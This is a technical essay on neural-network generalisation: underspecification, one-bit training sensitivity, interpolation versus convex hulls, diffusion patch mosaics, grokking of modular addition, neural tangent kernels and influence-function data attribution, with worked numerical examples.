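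In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues argued that such underspecification is common in practical machine learning. One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and recover at a rate γ. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − γ, so early case counts can be used to estimate the difference between the two rates but not each rate separately.

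Suppose the number of infected people initially grows at a rate of 0.2 per day. An infection rate of β = 0.3 and a recovery rate of γ = 0.1 fit this growth and give a peak at which 30% of the population is infected. Rates of β = 0.6 and γ = 0.4 fit it equally well but give a peak of only 6%. More precise counts from the first days would barely help to choose between the two pairs, but counts from later in the epidemic would.

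D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random choices. The networks had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test photographs but varied much more on some kinds of altered photographs, such as pixelated ones. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina likewise differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. In both cases, the standard test could not show which networks would perform best under the new conditions.

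### A difference of one bit

The 100 BERT models differed in many random choices, but a far smaller difference may be enough to produce a different model. In 2021 Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen reported that changing one bit of one parameter could cause as much variation as several sources of randomness combined. Ly and Gong (2025) trained about 500,000 networks to investigate why. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their study, *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, in November 2026.

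Their explanation uses basins of attraction. A basin is the set of all starting points from which training reaches the same destination. Normally, a starting point well inside a basin can move slightly without changing the outcome. In a "riddled" basin, every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead somewhere else. Let g(ε) be the probability that two starting points at most ε apart lead to different destinations. For small ε,

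g(ε) ∝ ε^φ.

If φ is 1, halving the distance halves the probability. For a network with two hidden units, the preprint gives φ as about 0.08, so the distance must shrink by a factor of nearly 6,000 to halve the probability.

The main experiment trained networks with 12,036 parameters on MNIST digits, with half the training labels deliberately wrong. Ly and Gong fixed the order of the examples and used processors that give the same result each time, so identical starting points always led to identical networks. But φ was indistinguishable from zero, so moving two different starting points closer together barely changed how often they reached different destinations. When they differed by only the last bit of a stored weight, 47.7% of pairs still did.

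Nearly half the pairs reached different destinations, but they may still have behaved similarly. The researchers defined a destination by which units in the last hidden layer had shrunk to nothing, and networks that lose different units can still give mostly the same answers. Networks from almost identical starting points disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs. That is not negligible for networks that classify about 97.6% of test digits correctly. Two networks that each get 2.4% of the digits wrong can disagree on at most 4.8%, so many of their mistakes must differ for them to disagree on 2.9%.

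A lower learning rate made training repeatable, but in most of the setups it also made the networks perform worse. The sensitivity therefore depends partly on the learning rate, which engineers choose for other reasons. Ly and Gong derived riddled basins only for the tiny network. In the larger ones, including a BERT model, they found signs consistent with riddling but did not prove it. All of the networks were much smaller than today's largest language models.

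### When the training signal settles the answer

Much of this evidence fits the view that runs agree on inputs like their training data and diverge on inputs for which the data did not determine the output. The 100 BERT models agreed on ordinary sentence pairs but diverged on pairs that exposed a shortcut, and D'Amour's image classifiers agreed on ordinary photographs but diverged on altered ones. The agreement between diffusion models was also on ordinary faces, and it weakened when the two training sets had different statistics.

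Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, reproduced the main finding about faces but also found that models trained on different faces can disagree when there is little noise. They added noise to clean photographs, instead of starting from pure noise, and compared the directions in which two models, each trained on a separate set of 100,000 faces, moved the image. The directions were very similar with strong noise (σ = 1), but their cosine similarity was only about 0.55 with σ = 0.001. The inputs with σ = 0.001 were almost perfect photographs of faces, so they lay very close to the data manifold.

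The training loss probably explains this disagreement. It measures squared error, so the penalty for leaving noise of σ = 0.001 in place is only a millionth of the penalty for leaving noise of σ = 1. Training therefore does little to make such small corrections accurate. The finished images still looked alike, but Pavlova and Wei found that at very low noise the model's output was further from the clean photograph than its input was. Even close to the training data, two models may disagree unless the loss penalises the differences between them.

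The disagreement in the one-bit study is harder to explain this way, because the digits were ordinary. The wrong training labels may have left some of them ambiguous, but Ly and Gong report the same kind of sensitivity without wrong labels. The gap between architectures in Mao's experiment also appeared on ordinary test photographs. Even with plentiful, familiar data, two models can agree on most answers and still differ on some.

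A model's initial parameters can determine what it learns from a dataset. In subliminal learning, for example, a model trained on another model's outputs picks up one of that model's traits, even though the outputs seem unrelated to the trait. This happens mainly when the two models began with the same parameters.

Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with what a powerful AI would choose in situations unlike its training, where it would have options that no earlier system had. Agreement between networks about ordinary faces, or disagreement about a few digits, is only weak evidence about whether such choices would repeat. For a closer test, researchers could follow the design of the BERT experiment and train a large model several times on the same data, changing only the random choices. They could then compare what the copies do when an unfamiliar situation forces them to trade one goal against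 another. If the copies chose differently, safety tests on one would be a poor guide to how another would behave. If they chose alike, their shared data and inductive bias would be determining their behaviour even in situations that the training examples did not cover.

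## Whether generalisation is interpolation between examples

According to Chollet, a neural network arrives at answers to new inputs by interpolating along the data manifold. In 2021 Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued that interpolation, as mathematicians usually define it, almost never happens in machine learning.

### New inputs rarely lie between old ones

Balestriero and colleagues say that a model interpolates when the new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs. The hull is the set of all weighted averages

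a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a filled triangle.

In one dimension, the hull is the range from the smallest example to the largest, and a new number falls within the range of 99 earlier draws from the same distribution 98% of the time. With 100 independent coordinates, a new point can be in the hull only if it falls within the earlier range on every axis. The chance of that is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. Even then the point may be outside the hull, because the hull leaves out the corners of the box that those ranges define.

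Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, which gives a threshold of 2^(d/2)/d training points. When d is 100, this is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion. They treat it as the threshold for a single new point to fall inside the convex hull of the training set, but it is the number of points at which at least one starts to fall inside the hull of the others. The training set must be far larger before a single new point is likely to fall inside its hull.

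To see why, suppose a new point x lies in the hull, which makes it a weighted average of training points. An average can't exceed all the values that go into it, so at least one training point must reach as far as x does in the direction of x. This puts x inside a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the original ball to that training point. The smaller ball has at most half the original radius, and so at most 1/2ᵈ of the volume. The chance that a new point lands in the hull of N points is therefore at most N/2ᵈ. The correction strengthens their case, since an even chance in 100 dimensions takes at least 2⁹⁹ points, or about 6 × 10²⁹.

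Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, both as pixels and as represented inside a network. In one test, they used a convolutional network trained on ImageNet to turn each image into 512 numbers. They picked some of these numbers at random and, using only those, counted how many test images fell in the hull of the training images.

| Dataset | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
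| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

They concluded that successful models extrapolate almost all the time, so lying in the hull is no guide to whether a model will generalise.

A low intrinsic dimension doesn't change this, because the hull depends on the smallest flat space that contains the data. Suppose the training inputs sit at every whole degree around a circle. A new point on the circle between two of them is always outside the hull, because the straight lines joining training points cut inside the circle. But it is within half a degree of a training input and less than 0.004% of the radius from the hull. If we describe each point by its angle instead, a new point at 10.5 degrees lies between the training inputs at 10 and 11.

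### Interpolation inside the network

Chollet means interpolation in the second sense, along a manifold that the network has learned. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for this kind of interpolation in small classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. He trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress the activity of those units into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstruct it. He then fed the reconstructed activity back into the classifier.

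Eight numbers per image, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. With eight or fewer, nearly all the test images lay in the convex hull of the training images. With 16, about half did, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare images inside and outside the hull. Whether the classifier got an image right depended mainly on the image's distance to the nearest training image, and being inside the hull had no reliable effect. He concluded that these networks do interpolate, but that closeness to the training examples is a better test of interpolation than being inside the hull.

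This reply makes the claim harder to refute. A classifier's last hidden layer places inputs of the same class close together, so a correctly classified image will usually lie near training images of its class, however the network computed its position. In the earlier even-or-odd task, a string's closest neighbours all have the opposite label. In a network that has learned this task, the last hidden layer might hold a single number, 0 for even and 1 for odd. Every new string would then occupy the same point as many training strings, and the network would seem to interpolate perfectly.

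The claim that generalisation is interpolation is falsifiable if researchers choose the space and the distance before they look at the network's answers. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) offers useful terms for such a test: "interpolation" for inputs inside the convex hull of the training inputs, "extrapolation" for inputs outside the hull but in the flat space that the training inputs span, and "hyperpolation" for inputs outside that space.

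Suppose the training images show a digit at various positions along a horizontal line, and we describe each image by the digit's position. Placing the digit between two of those positions is interpolation, and placing it further left than any of them is extrapolation. Moving it up is hyperpolation, because the training images never varied in that direction. Chollet says that networks can cope only with kinds of variation that are common in their training data, so he should expect a network to do badly when the digit moves up. A convolutional network may still do well, because its architecture, rather than its training data, makes it treat an object much the same wherever it appears.

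### How image generators recombine patches

Diffusion models allow a more exact test, because researchers can work out what a perfectly trained one would do. At each step the model estimates the clean image behind a noisy image z. The estimate with the lowest training loss is a weighted average of the training images xᵢ, with weights

wᵢ ∝ exp(−|z − xᵢ|² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the squared distances from z to two training images are 10 and 12. When σ² is 10, the weights are 52% and 48%. When σ² is 0.1, the nearer image has over 99.99% of the weight. As the noise falls, the model homes in on one training image and copies it. Here ideal interpolation between whole images ends in memorisation, so the originality of real generators must come from falling short of the ideal.

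Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, traced this shortfall to two properties of convolutional networks, locality and equivariance. Locality means that the network adjusts each pixel using only a patch around it, and equivariance means that it treats a patch the same way wherever the patch appears. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser under these two limits. It computes the same kind of weighted average, but separately for each pixel, over patches from anywhere in any training image.

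Different parts of the picture can now come to match different training images. In the finished picture, each pixel has the colour at the centre of whichever training patch most resembles its surroundings. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The denoiser can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the 3 by 3 patch centred on it. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

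A training set can also cover the space of patches more densely than the space of whole images. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026), which extends the theory to images built from a finite set of values, compares the sizes of the two spaces. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images but only 2⁹, or 512, possible patches of 3 by 3, so a modest training set could include every patch.

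Kamb and Ganguli compared images produced by their formula with those produced by trained networks from the same starting noise. They had to measure one quantity from the trained networks, the patch size, which shrinks as an image takes shape. On four collections of small images, the median agreement (r², where 1 is a perfect match) was about 0.9 or higher. The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process each patch is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can start to become a leg when there are already two elsewhere.

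Many image generators also have attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence one another. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the theory's median agreement with the network fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only memorises. The network often seemed to form a recognisable object from the mosaic. How attention does this is still unexplained. The theory was also tested on images 32 pixels wide, so it may leave out much of what large generators do.

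Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the architecture, but *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that it comes from the images. Nearby pixels in photographs tend to vary together, so relying on nearby pixels helps a model whatever its design. The architecture seems to matter too, since the convolutional network in the previous section did much worse on shuffled pixels.

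*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) put these theories into a common framework and improved on them. Earlier versions gave every pixel in a patch equal weight when comparing the patch with training patches. Letting the weights vary smoothly and fitting them to a trained network brought the formulas closer to that network's output. Adding mirror images of the training pictures also helped.

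Chollet is roughly right about the patches of an image that these generators produce. The model matches each patch to similar patches from its training images, blending them early in generation and nearly copying one by the end. The whole picture, however, can be far from every training picture and from any blend of them.

### A network that learns to add on a clock

The clearest support for the procedures view comes from a task where blending neighbours cannot work. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, that is, to add them and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112.

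The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 7 is closer to 8 than to 90. The closest training examples to a new pair are therefore pairs that share one of its two numbers, and none of those has the same answer as the new pair. Copying or averaging their answers would always fail, yet the network eventually answered nearly all the unseen pairs correctly.

It did so by turning numbers into angles. An ordinary clock illustrates the method with 12 numbers instead of 113. To add 9 and 5, the steps are:

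1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour, and store the angle's cosine and sine. The number 9 becomes 270 degrees, stored as (0, −1), and 5 becomes 150 degrees, stored as (−0.87, 0.5).

2. Combine them using the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The result is (0.5, 0.87), the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

3. Score each possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between 60 degrees and the angle of c. The answer 2 scores 1, the answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8 scores −1. The highest score wins.

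With 113 numbers, neighbouring answers on a single clock would have almost identical scores, so the network used five clocks at once. Each step of 1 turns their hands by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360/113 degrees, respectively. If all five clocks count equally, the right answer scores 5, while an answer too large by 1 scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues found these sines and cosines in the network's weights and activity. To check that the network depended on them, they removed parts of its output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the errors much worse, while keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%.

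During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, it still answered unseen pairs poorly, but removing the five frequencies hurt its answers to the training pairs more and more as it came to rely on the clocks instead of memory. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, after the network had built its procedure, weight decay removed the memorised answers and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply.

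Memorising the pairs and adding angles both fit the training data exactly, so the data alone did not determine which method the networks learned. The networks failed to generalise on this task without weight decay or some other regularisation. With enough training pairs, the delay before generalisation disappeared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same task.

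Image generators can learn such a procedure too. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model trained to do modular addition with images also generalised late and combined periodic features using trigonometric identities. Matching patches would not produce the right sum.

The network has learned a circle on which unseen pairs land where training pairs with the same sum already lie, so its last step can still be called interpolation. But that description leaves out the hard part of the task, which was finding the circle and moving the points to the right places on it.

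### Counting by moving along a curve

Modular addition is an artificial task with a tiny set of inputs, but researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published October 2025) examines how the model determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails. The model receives tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

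Averaging a model's internal state over many passages for each character count from 1 to 150 produced a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation in these averages. The curve is a manifold in the model's internal states, with an intrinsic dimension of one.

The model then compares the count with the line width by rotating one curve against another. In a simplified version, each character is two degrees of a circle, so a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If the model always turns the count by 16 degrees, the two line up exactly when eight characters are left, whatever the width. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare tokens and move information between them, do something like this. Several heads turn the curve by different amounts, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. If the model stored counts along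 a straight line, multiplying the count by the width would give a product that kept growing and didn't show when the edge was near.

Finally, the model represents the space left and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the model's internal state. In one prompt, the last line had reached 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. When they replaced the part of the state that represents 42 with the average for another count, this changed whether the model started a new line. Deleting the six-dimensional space made predictions much worse only where a new line was due.

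In this model, the surface and the procedure are two descriptions of the same computation. The model compares two quantities, as a program would, by rotating curves. It also interpolates. Ten features can represent all 150 counts because two or three neighbouring features are active at once, and blending them gives the counts in between. The procedure is less exact than a computer's counter. Early in the network, a count read from the internal state is typically off by about five characters, and some sequences of characters disrupt the counting altogether.

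Following such a curve was practical because the researchers knew what quantity to look for. They warn that the method may be hard to apply to concepts that are not easily quantified.

### Chollet's limits and the ARC-AGI results

In chapter 19 of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet draws strong conclusions from the idea that networks interpolate. He calls a trained model a static database of patterns and small programs, and says a language model is "helpless" when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data. He also says language models add large numbers with only about 70% accuracy unless they can run code. He argues that this is because a chain of smooth geometric transformations is a very poor fit for step-by-step logic such as carrying digits.

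The chapter doesn't specify the models or the length of the numbers behind its 70% figure, so the figure is hard to compare with later results. The explanation is also too sweeping, because the modular addition network is a chain of continuous transformations and still follows a discrete rule almost perfectly. But that network only handles 113 symbols and never has to carry a digit, so it doesn't show that a network will learn to add numbers of any length.

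Chollet created ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, to measure how well AI copes with novelty. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet reports that language models grew roughly 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but that their score without extra reasoning at test time rose only from 0% to around 10%.

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle, and 88% at over $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet accepted this as a sign of "genuine fluid intelligence". He attributed it to test-time adaptation, in which a system searches, reasons or trains further while it works on a problem. o3 scored much lower on a harder version of the test released in March 2025. Chollet thought the methods of the time would not be enough to solve that version.

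Even so, o3 solved most of the puzzles in the first version, which is evidence against the description "helpless". Chollet designed each puzzle to have its own logic, so that no solver could succeed by memorising strategies from earlier ones.

### What reasoning and search add

The o3 scores came from a system that reasons at length before it answers, whereas Chollet's argument is mainly about a trained network on its own. There are several ways to make such a network more capable.

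| Component | When it acts | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Before use | A fitted function that predicts the next token |
| Reinforcement learning | Before use | Training on the model's own attempts, with rewards for good ones |
| Long reasoning | While answering | Many uses of the fitted function, each building on earlier output |
| Search | While answering | Many attempts, with some way to choose among them |

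Reinforcement learning still adjusts parameters, so it fits Chollet's description of a curve that stays fixed after training. But the model trains on its own attempts, and a rewarded attempt can contain something no person has written, so the training data can extend beyond the region that human text covers.

Long reasoning changes what interpolation can achieve. Take Chollet's example, 4357 + 8936. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit strings, too many to learn one by one. If the model writes out the sum column by column, each step combines two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, and there are only 200 such combinations. A model could learn all of them from examples and then apply them in order:

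- 7 + 6 gives 3, carry 1
- 5 + 3 + 1 gives 9, carry 0
- 3 + 9 + 0 gives 2, carry 1
- 4 + 8 + 1 gives 13

The answer is 13,293. Each step could be a simple lookup, but together the steps form an exact procedure for adding numbers of any length, as long as the model tracks the current column correctly. But if each step is right 99% of the time, a four-column sum is right 96% of the time and a hundred-column sum only 37%.

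Search helps most when a computer can check the answer. If a network solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred, 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one success, and a proof checker can pick it out. The whole system would then look reliable on a problem that the network alone almost always fails. Search is less useful without a good check, because it is unclear which attempt to keep.

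A system's success on a new problem doesn't show how much the fitted function contributed in a single pass. Chollet's account of intelligence allows for such successes. He suggests that almost everything new recombines a fairly small number of reusable ideas, as a kaleidoscope makes endless patterns from a few glass beads. A proof can be new as a whole even if each of its steps resembles steps in earlier proofs. A system might then use interpolation to suggest each step, and reasoning and search to find an order in which the steps lead to a proof.

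## Predicting the effect of adding or removing training examples

If a model's behaviour follows its training data, we should be able to calculate the effect of changing the data without retraining the model. The line f(x) = wx + b was a simple case. Raising the target at input 1 by one unit raised the output at input 3 by two units, whatever the starting values of w and b. A similar calculation works for a neural network, but only over one short step of training. Extending it to a whole training run is much harder.

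### How one training step affects other inputs

Take a single example with input xᵢ and target yᵢ, and let eᵢ = f(w; xᵢ) − yᵢ be the network's error on it. With the square loss ½eᵢ², the gradient of the loss is the error times the gradient of the output. One step of gradient descent therefore changes the parameters by

Δw = −η eᵢ ∇f(xᵢ),

where ∇f(xᵢ) lists how fast the output at xᵢ changes with each parameter. A small change Δw alters the output at any other input x by about ∇f(x) · Δw, so

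Δf(x) ≈ −η eᵢ ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ).

The learning rate and the error are the same for every x, so only the inner product of the two gradients varies. It acts as a measure of similarity between x and xᵢ. If it is positive, the outputs at both inputs move in the same direction. If it is zero, the output at x does not change, and if it is negative, the output at x moves in the opposite direction to the output at xᵢ.

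For the line, ∇f(x) is (x, 1), so the similarity between x and x′ is xx′ + 1. Input 1 has a similarity of 2 to itself, 4 to input 3, 0 to input −1 and −1 to input −2. Training on input 1 therefore moves the output at 3 twice as far as the output at 1, so a higher similarity does not always mean that two inputs are closer together.

In a network, the similarity depends on the weights. Consider one hidden layer, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, uⱼ · x), and write hⱼ(x) for the output of unit j. The similarity between x and x′ is

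Σⱼ [hⱼ(x) hⱼ(x′) + aⱼ² x · x′],

where the sum includes only units that are active for both inputs. Training on one thing therefore changes behaviour on another to the extent that the network uses the same units for both. If a language model handled requests in English and Welsh with largely the same units, training it on English examples would also change its Welsh answers. With separate units, the Welsh answers would stay much as they were. The error matters too, because an example that the network already answers correctly has no effect on anything.

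### The neural tangent kernel

Theorists call this inner product the neural tangent kernel. Kernel methods, described earlier as sums of bumps placed on the training inputs, use a fixed similarity measure. If a network's similarity measure also stayed fixed, training the network would amount to using a kernel method, which mathematicians understand well.

As Simon and colleagues explain, this happens in networks with infinitely wide hidden layers and the usual scale of starting weights. Each weight barely moves during training, but the many small changes add up to a large change in the output. With small steps and the square loss, the trained network is the same as a kernel regression. The architecture determines the kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are, and the training labels affect only how much each example counts.

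In real networks the similarity changes during training. A model with four parameters shows how:

f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂.

The similarity between two inputs is (u₁² + v₁²)x₁x₁′ + (u₂² + v₂²)x₂x₂′. If all four parameters start at 0.1, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a similarity of 0.02 − 0.02 = 0, so a training step on one doesn't change the model's output on the other. When the model is trained on both inputs with the label 1, it learns to rely on x₁, so u₁ and v₁ grow to about 1 while u₂ and v₂ stay small. The similarity between the two inputs rises to about 2, and a further step on either would change both outputs almost equally.

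Theorists call training "lazy" when the similarity barely changes and "rich" when it adapts to the task. In one experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by a large constant, its hidden weights hardly moved, even though the loss fell. With a small constant, the weights grew and lined up with those of the smaller network. Fixed-kernel theory leaves out rich learning, so it often overestimates how many examples a network needs. It may suit fine-tuning better, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to lazy.

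### Domingos's theorem

Pedro Domingos allowed for the changing similarity by adding it up along the whole path of training. His theorem, in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), covers any architecture whose output is a differentiable function of its parameters. If the steps are small enough, the trained model has approximately the form

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b.

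Here K, the path kernel, is the tangent kernel accumulated over training, aᵢ is an average of the error signal from example i, and b is the output before training. For the line that started with slope 2 and intercept −2, the final output of 8 at input 3 is the sum of 4 from the starting line and 4 from the one training example.

A network that had learned a procedure by gradient descent would also satisfy Domingos's theorem, so the theorem does not show that a trained network only compares new inputs with old ones. In an ordinary kernel machine, someone chooses the similarity measure before training. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains that with a typical measure, the closest training examples account for the answer, which makes the model easy to interpret. Domingos's kernel is known only after training, and it contains everything the network has learned about which inputs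 belong together. Unlike an ordinary coefficient, each aᵢ also changes with x, because it weights the error signal throughout training by the similarity between xᵢ and x at the time.

The sum also doesn't show what would have happened without an example. Suppose the line's training set contains two identical copies of its example. Each copy accounts for 2 of the 4 units that training added at input 3, yet if one were removed, training on the other would produce the same line.

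### Influence functions

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to estimate the effect of removing an example. Each example has a weight βᵢ in the total loss, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the example is removed. An influence function measures how fast some output φ of the trained model changes as βᵢ moves away from 1.

At the lowest point of the total loss, the gradients of all the examples cancel. Increasing βᵢ slightly upsets this balance, and the parameters shift until the gradients cancel again. The size of the shift depends on the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives that records how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. The resulting formula is

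influence of example i on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Like the one-step formula, this compares two gradients, but the inverse Hessian between them accounts for how the other examples resist the change. Removing example i changes φ by about minus its influence.

We can check this by hand for the earlier line through the origin, f(x) = wx. It was fitted to two examples, input 1 with target 2 and input 2 with target 2, and the best slope was 1.2. The Hessian is 1² + 2² = 5. For the example at input 1, the error is −0.8 and the gradient of the loss is also −0.8, so its influence on the slope is 0.8/5 = 0.16. Removing this example should therefore lower the slope to 1.04. Retraining on the other example alone gives a slope of exactly 1.

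| Removed | Estimated slope | Slope after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The example at input 1 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| The example at input 2 | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| One of 100 copies of the example at input 2 | 1.20160 | 1.20161 |
| All 100 copies of the example at input 2 | 1.36 | 2.00 |

The last two rows use a dataset with 100 copies of each example. The estimate has the right sign in every row, but it is accurate only when the removed examples contribute a small share of H. For a single example, the true change equals the estimated change divided by 1 − xᵢ²/H. For the example at input 2, this divisor is 0.992 when it is one of 200 examples and 0.2 when it is one of two.

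The formula assumes that training has reached a lowest point and that the Hessian has an inverse, and neural networks violate these assumptions. An overparameterised network has many directions in which the loss is flat, so its Hessian has no inverse. To get around this, researchers usually add a small amount of artificial curvature in every direction, which is called damping. The Hessian is also very large, with about 162 billion entries for the digit network's 402,433 parameters.

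### Language models in 2023

Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to much larger models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They used EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer with smaller matrices, on four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

Retraining such models to check the estimates would have taken far too much compute. The researchers instead compared the estimates with the result of adjusting the trained model slightly while a penalty kept it close to the original. Agreement between the two shows that the approximation of the Hessian works, but not that the model would have behaved as predicted if an example had been missing from the start.

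In the smaller models, the most influential passages tended to share words with the text under study, while in larger models the connection was more abstract. This fits the idea that similarity between examples is learned. But Grosse and colleagues analysed only pretrained models, so their results concern how a model became able to produce a response and don't show why a finished assistant gives that response rather than another.

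### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have tested their estimates against actual retraining. They pick many random subsets of the data, retrain the model without each one in turn, and compare the predicted and actual losses on a test question. The usual score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the outcomes in the right order and around 0 if they are no better than guesses.

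*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes how a slight change in the weight given to a training example would affect the final output, without using the Hessian. Training is a long chain of calculations, so the method can find this derivative exactly by applying the chain rule backwards through the run. It predicts the result of one particular run, with the model's starting weights and the order of examples fixed. If these varied, part of the outcome would depend on chance, and no method could predict that part from the data.

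The older influence formulas for following a training run assume plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW. On GPT-2, this version raised the correlation from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate.

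Bayesian influence functions replace the inverse Hessian with sampling. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, let the trained parameters wander under random noise and recorded the losses as they went. If the losses on a training example and a test question rise and fall together, giving that example more weight should lower both. In symbols, the influence is

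−Cov(ℓᵢ, φ),

where Cov is the covariance over the sampled parameters. For the line with two examples, this gives the same influence of 0.16 on the slope as the classical formula.

| Method | Model | What the researchers removed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, image classifier | 1% of training data | 0.96 |
| MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma, 2 billion parameters, fine-tuning | 1% of fine-tuning data | 0.97 |
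| AdamW version, Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning | One example from one step | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| EK-FAC, Kreer and colleagues | Pythia, 14 million parameters, fine-tuning | Half of fine-tuning data | 0.22 |
| Bayesian influence, Kreer and colleagues | Pythia, 14 million parameters, fine-tuning | Half of fine-tuning data | 0.11 |

The scores are not strictly comparable, because removing half the data is a much harder test than removing 1%. On an image classifier with 2 million parameters, the Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues also ran it on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, but there they measured only the computing resources it used. When they repeated the whole image classifier experiment with different random choices, the scores varied considerably, which led them to question either the score itself or whether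 influence functions capture real effects.

### Cost and the size of the change

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) measured MAGIC again. On a ResNet-9 with 10 million parameters, its correlation was 0.91 when 1% of the data was removed and 0.78 when 5% was removed. The drop has the same cause as the errors in the regression example. A slope measured at the full dataset becomes less reliable further from it. On a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories, the correlation stayed above 0.99 at both levels, as one would expect if fine-tuning is nearly lazy.

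MAGIC takes a lot of compute when there are many test questions. Each calculation predicts the effect of every possible small removal on only one question, and takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Retraining the model once shows the effect of a single removal on every question. Chen and colleagues reduced the compute MAGIC needs by tracing combinations of questions back through training. With 100 calculations for 500 questions, the correlation between predicted and actual effects when 1% of the training examples were removed was 0.45 for the image classifier and 0.55 for the language model.

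The method also requires smooth training, in which a slightly larger change to the data has a slightly larger effect. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that many standard training procedures are not smooth. Any method that extrapolates from a slope would be hard to apply to the networks in which changing the last bit of one weight often led training to a different solution. A few hundred steps of preliminary training are often enough to make the rest of training smooth, but the estimates then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.

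### Long training runs

Small errors accumulate over a training run. Deng and colleagues found that their estimates became less accurate as the learning rate increased and as more training steps followed the example. For examples near the end of training, the estimates ranked the effects almost perfectly at every learning rate they tried.

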